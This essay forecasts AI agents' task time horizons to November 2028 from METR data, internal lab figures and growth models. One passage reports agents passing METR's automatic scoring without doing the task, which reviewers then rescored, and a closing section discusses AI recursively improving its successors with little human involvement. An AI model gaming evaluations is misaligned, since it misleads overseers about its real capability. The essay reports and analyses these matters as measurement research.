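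An agent with a 50% average success rate may still consistently succeed or fail on many individual tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again helps only on tasks with mixed results. The average success rate is irrelevant to someone whose work consists mostly of tasks that the agent always fails.

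Failures unrelated to task length reduce the 80% horizon proportionally much more than the 50% horizon. Suppose that 10% of tasks in the earlier example fail because the instructions are ambiguous or a tool is broken. The 50% horizon then falls from 4 hours to 2.9 hours, and the 80% horizon falls from 35 minutes to 13 minutes. If more than 20% of tasks fail this way, there is no 80% horizon, because the model can't reach 80% success on tasks of any length.

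METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. In the example, that horizon would be about 25 seconds. Measuring it would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could determine the result.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest.

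When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the suite, the data set only a loose upper limit on the length of tasks it can complete. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval was 4.4 times the central estimate on the original tasks. Adding more long tasks reduced this to 2.3 times, but the interval still ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which mattered most for the leading models at the time. Suppose a model solves 7 of those 14, and that β is 0.5. If these tasks alone determined the fit, solving one more would lengthen the horizon by about 50%, and solving two more would more than double it. The real fit uses all the tasks, so the effect is smaller. But a developer could still lengthen its model's measured horizon considerably by training on problems similar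 to METR's machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, or by luck.

By spring 2026 the suite was no longer hard enough for the best models. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and its estimates for these models have wide intervals, such as 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons double every four months, that range covers about 11 months of progress.

Cheating is another source of error. Agents sometimes find a way to pass the automatic scoring without doing the task. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people then review the suspicious ones and change scores where necessary. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures to more than 270 if they counted as successes. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress at the same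 pace. Adding more tasks would not resolve it, because it comes from a scoring decision.

The true horizons may be longer than the suite can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR staff member in early 2026, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions), or converted a very large game to run on another system. These jobs would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. The staff member no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and doubted that METR could write enough new software tasks of the same kind to keep up.

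METR also doesn't test every leading model. Its tracker lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a measured time horizon, and a single evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Because some models are untested and the results are imprecise, the mid-2026 data can't distinguish a doubling time of three months from one of five.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, attempts to extend the range. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The 2025 paper gave a doubling time of seven months, not the four that the summary attributes to the original plot. Four months is closer to METR's later estimate for models since 2023.

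### Hours on the tests, minutes at work

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares METR's chart with work inside AI companies. He found that AI agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

For comparison, he used ECI scores to roughly estimate the 80% horizons METR's test would show for such models. Among the models METR has tested, that horizon doubles with about every five ECI points. His estimates were 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the internal figure for Google, which works out to about nine hours and six hours.

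Naam's gap thus compares internal data with a projection from an index, not with a METR measurement. On Naam's reading, Claude Mythos Preview had the longest 80% horizon in METR's data at that point, at about four hours. That is 15 times the OpenAI figure and 27 times the Google one. These ratios don't depend on extending the index beyond the tested range, but they are probably too low because the internal data come from later and presumably stronger models.

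Another part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by the time taken by contractors who are new to the code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix real issues in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it. Models did about as well on these issues as their horizons predicted when length was measured by contractor time. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the time its own researchers would need, a factor of 5 to 18 would reduce the 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam acknowledges the difference in human times, but he puts it at up to tenfold and considers the remaining gap too large to dismiss.

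OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) allows a rough check, because it gives the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own in March and October. The task lengths and success rates are both estimates. The results in the lower half of the table come from drawing METR's curve through each month's two success rates, with each range of task lengths represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

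| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is close to METR's trend. The implied 80% horizon grew only 1.3-fold. Naam claims that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's chart suggests. That claim is about 80% success, where it seems to hold, but it would be much weaker at 50%.

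The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the results, because they describe tasks far shorter than those in the data. If agents had completed 33% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. The match between the table's 16 minutes and Naam's figure is partly luck, since he used more detailed data and then adjusted them.

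The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. That is 14 to 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, and about half of Naam's ratio for OpenAI. On METR's tests, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours falls between the horizons of o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in April and August 2025. By this measure, agents doing OpenAI's research in October 2026 were 14 to 18 months behind the test results.

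The slow growth at 80% probably has to do with how much the tasks differ. Agents' success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% on launching one, and 25% on writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports the rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. When agents often fail at some kinds of work regardless of length, their overall success rate can reach 80% only on very short tasks. The 80% horizon then mostly reflects the hardest kinds of work, even if agents are improving quickly at the others.

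As agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer tasks of the same length, which would make success rates rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI measures completion without help, so a task that an agent nearly finished before a researcher stepped in counts the same as one where it made no progress. But TechRadar also reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, so some recorded successes may overstate what the agents achieved.

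Defenders of the time horizon can also point out that METR never presented it as a measure of ordinary work. METR says on its tracker that the tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, that a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could complete in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with different horizon lengths, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. On this view, the chart is useful for its growth rate, but the horizon length needs a conversion factor for each kind of work.

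This defence works only if the conversion factor stays roughly constant. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so at a doubling time of four months, models would complete real work of any given length about 20 months after they complete tests of that length. A forecast for November 2028 could allow for that delay. But the gap at 80% success seems to have widened between March and October 2026. If it keeps widening, the delay will grow too, and seven months of data from one company are too few to show whether that will happen.

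### Tasks that need judgement

Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. For coding and mathematics, a computer can often check the answer. Training a model to choose promising research directions is much harder, because the results may take months to appear and experts may disagree about them. A trend measured on checkable tasks therefore may not hold for such work, even when both take a person the same number of hours.

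METR's November update included two tests of judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff saw progress but found none of the designs useful. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on the design task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings show the direction of progress but can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

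METR reports that agents also score substantially lower on software tasks when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests grade it.

Judgement and collaboration matter more as tasks get longer. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) observes that all the tasks in its suite are self-contained, whereas most tasks that take people months require working with others. None of the suite's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person, so METR cannot say whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. The suite's tasks are fairly similar to spending months writing a compiler to a fixed specification, but not to running a research team for the same length of time.

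## How the assumed rate changes the answer for November 2028

A projected time horizon for election day depends on a starting value, a doubling time and the number of days in between. Suppose the 50% horizon is 16 hours on 4 December 2026 and doubles every 122 days, or about every four months. In the 704 days to the election on 7 November 2028, it doubles 704 / 122 = 5.77 times, which multiplies it by 2^5.77, or about 55. The horizon on election day is then about 870 hours, or a little over five months of work for a person at 167 working hours a month.

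Other plausible doubling times give very different answers. The table repeats the calculation for the original estimate by Kwa and colleagues, the trends METR fitted in January 2026, and a doubling time of 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the 3.6-month figure to METR's November 2026 update. The last two columns give the horizon on election day in working months.

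| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 704 days | From 16 hours on 4 December 2026 | From 40 hours on 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Original estimate, about seven months | 11-fold | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 196 days | Models since 2019 | 12-fold | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 41-fold | 4.0 | 16 |
| 122 days | About four months | 55-fold | 5.2 | 22 |
| 110 days | 3.6 months, November 2026 | 84-fold | 8.1 | 36 |
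| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 240-fold | 23 | 118 |

A task length of 16 hours grows to just over one working month by November 2028 if it doubles every 196 days, and to almost two working years if it doubles every 89 days.

The 16-hour figure is out of date. It was METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR was testing in March 2026. Faisal, relaying a report by The Information, writes that METR now finds recent models such as GPT-6 Astra able to finish tasks that take about a working week, or about 40 hours, presumably at 50% success. Astra came out on 3 September, 796 days before the election, so the projection has to start from that date. At a doubling time of 122 days, the higher starting value and 92 extra days of growth together roughly quadruple the result.

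The 40-hour figure comes secondhand, through two news reports, but it fits other evidence. Benjamin Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours from Anthropic's internal index. A horizon of 16 hours at the end of March that doubled every 122 days would have reached 39 hours by 3 September. METR changed its tasks between those dates, and 16 hours was only a lower bound, so part of this agreement may be coincidence.

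### How an error in the doubling time grows

Taking natural logarithms of the growth formula gives

ln X = ln X0 + (T/d) · ln 2

where X0 is the starting value, T the number of days and d the doubling time. If d changes by a small amount Δd, ln X changes by approximately

−(T/d) · ln 2 · (Δd/d)

The last factor, the relative error in the doubling time, is multiplied by (T/d) · ln 2. With T = 704 and d = 122, the multiplier is 4.0, so a 10% longer doubling time lowers ln X by about 0.4 and X by about a third. The exact fall in X is 30%, because the multiplier shrinks slightly as d grows.

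Errors in the other direction have a larger effect. If the doubling time is 10% shorter than 122 days, the horizon on election day is 56% longer. That 10% is almost exactly the difference between "about four months" and the newer figure of 3.6 months, which many readers would treat as the same.

The multiplier is also the natural logarithm of the projected growth, so 55-fold growth gives a multiplier of ln 55, or 4.0. Projections from faster trends are therefore more sensitive to the assumed rate. Lengthening the doubling time by 10% lowers the result by 20% for a trend that doubles every 196 days, and by 39% for one that doubles every 89 days.

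METR's 95% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Over 704 days, those two doubling times give 96-fold and 21-fold growth, which differ by almost a factor of five. Even a forecaster who fully trusted the data, the starting year and the exponential shape would face this range.

### Why dates look more certain than levels

The date on which the horizon crosses a fixed threshold H depends on the doubling time much more gently. The number of days until the crossing is

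t = d · log2(H/X0)

so a doubling time 10% longer makes the wait 10% longer. Starting from 16 hours in December 2026, the horizon has to double 3.4 times to reach one working month. At 122 days per doubling, that happens around 21 January 2028. A doubling time 10% longer delays it by about six weeks.

METR's January estimates range from 89 to 196 days per doubling. Month-long tasks arrive on about 1 October 2027 at the fastest rate and on about 27 September 2028 at the slowest, about a year later. On election day, the horizons from the two trends differ by a factor of 20.

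A forecaster who measures the horizontal gap between two lines on a chart might say "month-long tasks in early 2028, give or take half a year or so," which sounds fairly sure. Measuring the vertical gap between the same lines could give "between one month and two years of work on election day," which sounds as if the forecaster knows almost nothing.

A planner who cares about one particular capability should ask when AI will reach it, even though the date is uncertain for distant thresholds. AI becomes able to do tasks of a working year in August 2028 at the faster rate and in August 2030 at the slower one. Choosing a fixed day, such as the election, means forecasting how capable AI will be by then, and a modest disagreement about the rate looks enormous in those forecasts.

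### The starting value

An error in the starting horizon changes the election-day projection by the same factor, whatever the doubling time. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours spans a factor of 6.5, so this alone makes the projection uncertain by that much. Shortening the doubling time from 162 to 100 days multiplies the projection by about as much over 704 days.

These wide intervals come mostly from the choice of tasks. In its note on the measure's limitations, METR gives an interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a factor of 11. METR calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing tasks and recomputing the horizon for each. Samples with more hard tasks give a shorter horizon.

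Uncertainty in the human completion times is a separate source of error, which the standard analysis omits because it treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty, which widened the confidence intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since times from successful attempts alone underestimate the length of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

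Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected, since an error that makes all horizons 2.3 times too long doesn't change how quickly they double. Forecasters can therefore be more confident that the horizon will grow 55-fold from today's level than that it will reach five months.

Even a 10% error in the doubling time changes the projection for election day by 30 to 56%. ErnestScribbler also describes a bias that can't be tested with the available data. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easier tasks, and the slope of the trend is wrong.

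### Which years to fit

A long series gives a more precise growth rate than a short, recent one, but that rate may no longer apply. For models released at regular intervals with similar measurement errors, the error in the slope is proportional to the length of the series to the power −1.5, so halving the number of years makes the slope about 2.8 times as uncertain.

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave three doubling times from the data available in August 2025: about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the whole history. Later models allow a rough test of these rates. GPT-5, released that month, had a time horizon of 3.6 hours on METR's revised tasks. At the three rates, the frontier would have reached about 27, 15 and 13 hours by 3 September 2026. If the true figure on that date was 40 hours, the doubling time was 112 days,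 shorter than all three estimates.

The shortest series came closest because growth had sped up, but using it again will do worst if growth slows before 2028. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.5 months, from a four-month trend for 2024–2025 and a three-month trend for 2025 alone, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, with the doubling time returning towards seven months. The 3.6-month doubling time METR reported in November 2026 shows no slowdown so far. The post also calculated that if the fast pace lasted through 2027, models in early 2028 would have horizons of about six months. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months gives about five months by then, so that projection is still roughly on course.

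The projection also depends on the success threshold. Commenters on the post pointed out that growth in the 80% horizon had returned to its older, slower rate after o3, while the 50% horizon kept rising quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 63 minutes, close to the slower trend. Within about two months METR was testing Claude Mythos Preview, whose 80% horizon Naam puts at four hours, nearly two doublings higher. An apparent change of trend based on three or four models can disappear with the next release.

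The Epoch Capabilities Index provides a partly independent check. Naam's rule equates five points on the index with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or once every 130 days.

The estimated growth rate can depend as much on which tasks are used as on which years. When METR moved to its revised task suite, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days for the same set of models. Over 704 days, a 109-day doubling time gives 88-fold growth and an 89-day doubling time gives 240-fold, so replacing some of the tasks multiplied the projection by 2.7. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old confidence interval, but also that the intervals are meant to cover an entirely new set of tasks. Because the two suites share many tasks, their results should have differed by less than the intervals allow.

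### Which models count as the frontier

METR and Epoch AI usually fit trends to models that beat every earlier release. A model can do this partly by luck. If ten models are equally good and the tests are noisy, the highest of their ten scores overstates what any of them can do. Forecasters who use only numbered flagship releases avoid some of this bias, but they may leave out the best model at the time.

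Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways to test whether the choice mattered, and reached the same broad conclusions each time. The first version used the models that set records, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third used the best score available on each day. The fourth did the same but drew straight lines between records, so that several releases close together would not look like a burst of progress.

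Unreleased models can make more difference. Including newer ones raised the estimated speed-up on Anthropic's capability index from 1.7 to 1.9, and Zvi quotes a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the higher figure. If time horizons grow in step with the index, replacing 1.7 with 1.9 shortens each doubling by about 10% and raises a 704-day projection by 60%. Outsiders can't redo the fit. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

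### Testing curves on data they have not seen

The projections so far assume a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Epoch AI tested that assumption in April 2026 by comparing eight curves on four measures: the ECI, METR's 50% horizon, and two indices, one built from mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

Four of the eight curves matter most for a projection to 2028. Applied to the logarithm of the time horizon, they mean the following.

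- A single straight line is ordinary exponential growth with a constant doubling time.
- Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, allow a jump and a change of slope between them.
- An exponential curve gives superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.
- A hyperbola also speeds up, and reaches infinity on a finite date.

To imitate forecasting on METR's data, Epoch AI fitted each curve to models released up to January 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the results of models released in the following months. It then added the next model to the data and refitted the curves, repeating this until the end of the series. The main score was the average error over the six months after each fit. To check whether the ranking depended on any single data point, Epoch AI removed one point at a time and counted a curve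 among the best if it ranked first in at least 5% of these trials.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The pair of lines did best across those three. It has a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and is two to three times as steep afterwards. Several accelerating curves did about as well on any single measure, so Epoch AI concluded that it could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

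WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under such limits. The WeirdML data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

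Two features of the test limit its use for 2028. Its longest forecasts covered 12 months, and the election is 23 months away. Most of its curves were straight or bent upwards, one could bend once in either direction, and none could level off at a ceiling.

Forecasting with the best-performing pair of lines amounts to extrapolating an exponential fitted only to reasoning models, which gives the short doubling times in the table above. The pair describes a change of slope that has already happened and cannot predict another.

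### An S-curve with its turning point in 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania proposed a levelling-off that Epoch AI's test left out. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

h = γ · σ(δ1 · t + δ2)

Here t is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ1 and δ2 set the steepness and timing. The estimated inflection point, when growth in minutes per month peaks, is 6 June 2025. By this estimate, the fastest progress was already over when the paper appeared in February 2026.

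METR had also considered S-curves and placed the inflection far in the future. The two groups measured errors differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts the same for an early model as for a recent one. Ge and his co-authors minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, where a 10% miss is an error of 16 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon but only 0.2 seconds for GPT-2. The latest few models therefore largely determine their curve, and in 2025 those models happened to lie near a straight line on a linear axis, as they would in the middle of an S-curve.

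An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes in August, so a curve with its inflection between them should flatten at roughly three to five hours. Claude Opus 4.5, also released in November 2025 but not in the fitted data, was already at 4.8 hours on those tasks. Using the revised suite's longer estimates for the 2025 models would raise the ceiling to about seven hours at most. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on that suite in February 2026, the month the paper was published, so the simple S-curve failed almost as soon as it came out.

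The paper's main model multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the gains from reasoning, because reasoning improves a strong model more than a weak one. The estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the underlying models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off.

AI progress passed both curves before they were expected to diverge. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 138 minutes, a seven-month doubling time gives about seven hours in July 2026, but METR had already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more that spring. By November, METR's reported doubling time had shortened to 3.6 months, whereas the doubling time on an S-curve always lengthens, and does so without limit after the inflection.

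The paper's stated goal was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous one. Its argument still holds even though its curve failed. It proves that when several technologies multiply one another's effects and each follows an S-curve, the total can grow roughly exponentially for a long time and then stop. In a simplified version with three evenly spaced technologies, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 as each one levels off. A steady trend continues only if new technologies replace those that have stopped improving. Anyone who extends METR's line to 2028 is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that another technology will follow reasoning models if the gains from reasoning end.

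### Why a good fit settles so little

The S-curve with the 2025 inflection gave the worst forecast, even though it had the best fit in the paper. Its typical error on the 15 models was about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 for METR's exponential and 14 for the two-part model. Ge and his co-authors warned that this comparison was unfair, because the curves were fitted by minimising different kinds of error and theirs have more parameters.

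The reason is visible in the equation. If h is a point on an S-curve with ceiling γ, and E is the exponential that it follows at the start, then

h = E · (1 − h/γ)

The S-curve is only 10% below the exponential when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, but a factor of 2 below when it reaches half. METR's measurements of individual models have been uncertain by more than a factor of 2, so an S-curve could be past its inflection point before the slowdown was clear in the data.

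Acceleration is hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose three curves start from 40 hours in September 2026 with a doubling time of 122 days. The first stays exponential, the second is an S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and in the third each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The ceiling and the speed-up are invented for illustration.

| | September 2027 | 7 November 2028 |
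|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 250 hours | 790 hours |
| Exponential | 320 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Superexponential | 410 hours | 42,000 hours |

After a year, the highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 1.7, which is well within the error of a single METR measurement. By the election, they differ by a factor of about 50. The third curve also reaches infinity in January 2030, which no real quantity can, so it must stop fitting the data at some point, even if it fits every model until then.

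Earlier superexponential forecasts show the risk of projecting too high. In the fast scenario of AI 2027, as Naam describes it, models would be completing months-long tasks on a METR-style scale by November 2026. METR's update puts them at about a week. Exponential growth with a recent doubling time therefore came closer than either a curve that levelled off, which was too low, or one that sped up, which was too high. That is a reason to give the exponential the most weight, but the failure of two alternatives doesn't prove that exponential growth will last until 2028.

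### Combining the errors

A prediction interval for election day should cover every error that could make the forecast differ from the measured result. These errors are simplest to combine when each is expressed as a number of doublings, because errors that multiply the horizon can then be added. If the errors are independent, the variance of their total is the sum of their variances.

Exponential growth from 40 hours gives about 3,700 hours, or 22 working months, by November 2028. METR's interval for the starting value spans a factor of 6.5, which is 2.7 doublings, or 1.35 each way. That interval is for an earlier model, but nothing suggests that newer ones are easier to measure. The confidence interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, adds 1.25 doublings each way over 796 days. Record-setting models also scatter around any trend line, which adds another 0.6 doublings each way if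 95% of them fall within a factor of 1.5 of the line.

√(1.35² + 1.25² + 0.6²) = 1.9

The combined error is 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.8 each way, so the interval runs from about six working months to seven working years. Adding the three errors directly would give 3.2 doublings, which is too wide because all three are unlikely to be at their extremes in the same direction.

This interval still depends on the trend staying the same. The doubling time has roughly halved since the original estimate, so a forecaster might reasonably let its average up to the election range from 89 days to seven months. The 1.25 doublings then become 2.6, and the interval widens to between three months and almost 15 years. Ho and colleagues' extrapolation to October 2028 had a much narrower interval for how far ahead it looked, because it appears to include only the error in the past growth rate.

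The errors in the starting value and the slope aren't fully independent. If METR overestimates the newest model's horizon, a line fitted through it will be both too high and too steep, and the two errors will compound. Simulation handles this better than adding the squares of the errors, which assumes they're independent. In each run, a forecaster would draw a random selection of tasks, recompute every model's horizon, and choose a starting year and a type of curve. They would then fit the curve, extend it to 7 November 2028 and add random scatter to reflect how much individual releases vary around the trend. After several thousand runs, the middle 90% of the values form the prediction interval. Each draw of tasks affects both the starting value and the slope, so the simulation preserves the link between their errors.

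The forecaster has to choose how often the simulation uses each curve. Tests on past data can inform that choice but, as the three curves above show, can't settle it. The forecast should present these weights as a judgement and show how the interval changes under different weights. Its central figure should be the median, because the superexponential curve can dominate the average. In the three illustrative results, that curve contributes nearly all of the average, which is more than 15,000 hours, four times the middle result.

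### Election day under each assumption

The following table is arithmetic, not a forecast. The first row assumes a horizon of 40 hours on 3 September 2026 and a constant doubling time of 122 days. Later rows keep these assumptions except where noted.

| Assumption | 50% time horizon on 7 November 2028, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 40 hours, doubling every 122 days | 22 months |
| Doubling time of 196 days | 4 months |
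| Doubling time of 110 days | 3 years |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 10 years |
| Starting value 2.5 times lower | 9 months |
| Starting value 2.5 times higher | 4.6 years |
| Start from 16 hours on 4 December 2026 | 5 months |
| Seven-month doubling time from January 2027 | 4 months |
| Seven-month doubling time from January 2028 | 10 months |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 5 months |
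| S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 | A few hours, already exceeded |
| Each doubling 10% quicker than the last | 21 years |

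## When the rate of progress itself changes

Extending a fitted curve gives forecasters no warning when the causes of growth change. Structural models project those causes instead. The rate of progress could change before November 2028 if developers add compute more slowly, AI speeds up AI research, or companies and governments deliberately slow development.

### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model the time horizon with two equations. The first is

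Y = F(A · C)

Here Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A · C is effective compute. F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly it speeds up research, and β is how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. Growth in A slows when A^β grows faster than E^λ and speeds up when it grows more slowly. The growth rate therefore settles where the two terms grow equally fast, which means that A grows λ/β times as fast as E.

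If developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both grow at the same rate g. Then

growth of Y = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ was constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. These are logarithmic growth rates, so compute growing 2 times a year grows half as fast as compute growing 4 times a year. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 14.

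The second equation has no term for research labour, human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits research. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without additional chips. When they add labour to the equation, the result stays the same as long as growth in labour and compute slows together. The result would no longer hold if AI systems supplied a growing share of the labour.

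The researchers tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute, so the log of the horizon should rise linearly with the log of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points, although the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. Correcting for how efficiently each model balanced size and training data raised this to 95%. But the researchers estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks and don't consider two families decisive.

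Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth continues at about the past rate until around 2028 and then slows. In this projection, models complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they complete tasks of that length seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The delay is longer for more distant milestones. If growth halves on 1 January 2028, a milestone due in July 2028 slips by six months, and one due in January 2030 slips by two years. The 80% horizon reaches any given length later than the 50% horizon, so more of its remaining growth falls in the slow period.

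A slowdown that starts in 2028 would have little time to affect the time horizon on election day, but it could still shorten it considerably. With a constant doubling time of 122 days, the projected horizon is 22 working months. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, the projection falls to about nine. The model assumes that horizons respond to compute immediately, but developers need time to train and release models. If the effect takes six months to appear, the horizon on election day is about 15 working months.

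The paper's dates already look too late, because they are based on a seven-month doubling time and growth has since been faster. If models could complete 40-hour tasks in September 2026, they were only about two doublings away from month-long tasks. Even with a doubling time of 14 months, they would reach that point in early 2029 rather than 2033.

Later evidence also casts doubt on the strict link between the two growth rates. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That finding covers only one company and measures progress with a benchmark index, not time horizons. Still, progress could not have sped up that way if it depended only on compute growth, as it does in this model. The missing factor may be research labour, including work done by AI systems.

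### How AI research could feed on itself

AI systems that write code, run experiments and suggest ideas help developers build better AI systems, which can then do more of this work. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement when AI systems design their successors with little or no human involvement. Whether this feedback loop sustains itself depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds research effort, but each further improvement requires more effort, because researchers tend to find the easier ideas first.

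Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 1.5 times as much research effort as the one before. If each doubling also lets AI systems double the total research effort, the next doubling takes 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, so progress accelerates without any more chips. If each doubling adds only 20% to the research effort, the next one takes 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25 times as long, and progress slows unless developers add researchers or compute.

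If research effort replaces E in the notation of Whitfill and colleagues and grows in proportion to A^θ, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λθ − β). The loop then sustains itself when λθ is greater than β. This condition depends on how quickly AI's contribution grows as AI improves, so AI could double the pace of research for a while without setting off a self-sustaining loop.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) puts most weight on "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and selecting and interpreting experiments. Once AI writes all the code, further gains in coding speed help less and less, because the project lacks the compute to run more experiments. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it could in principle let AI keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of chips.

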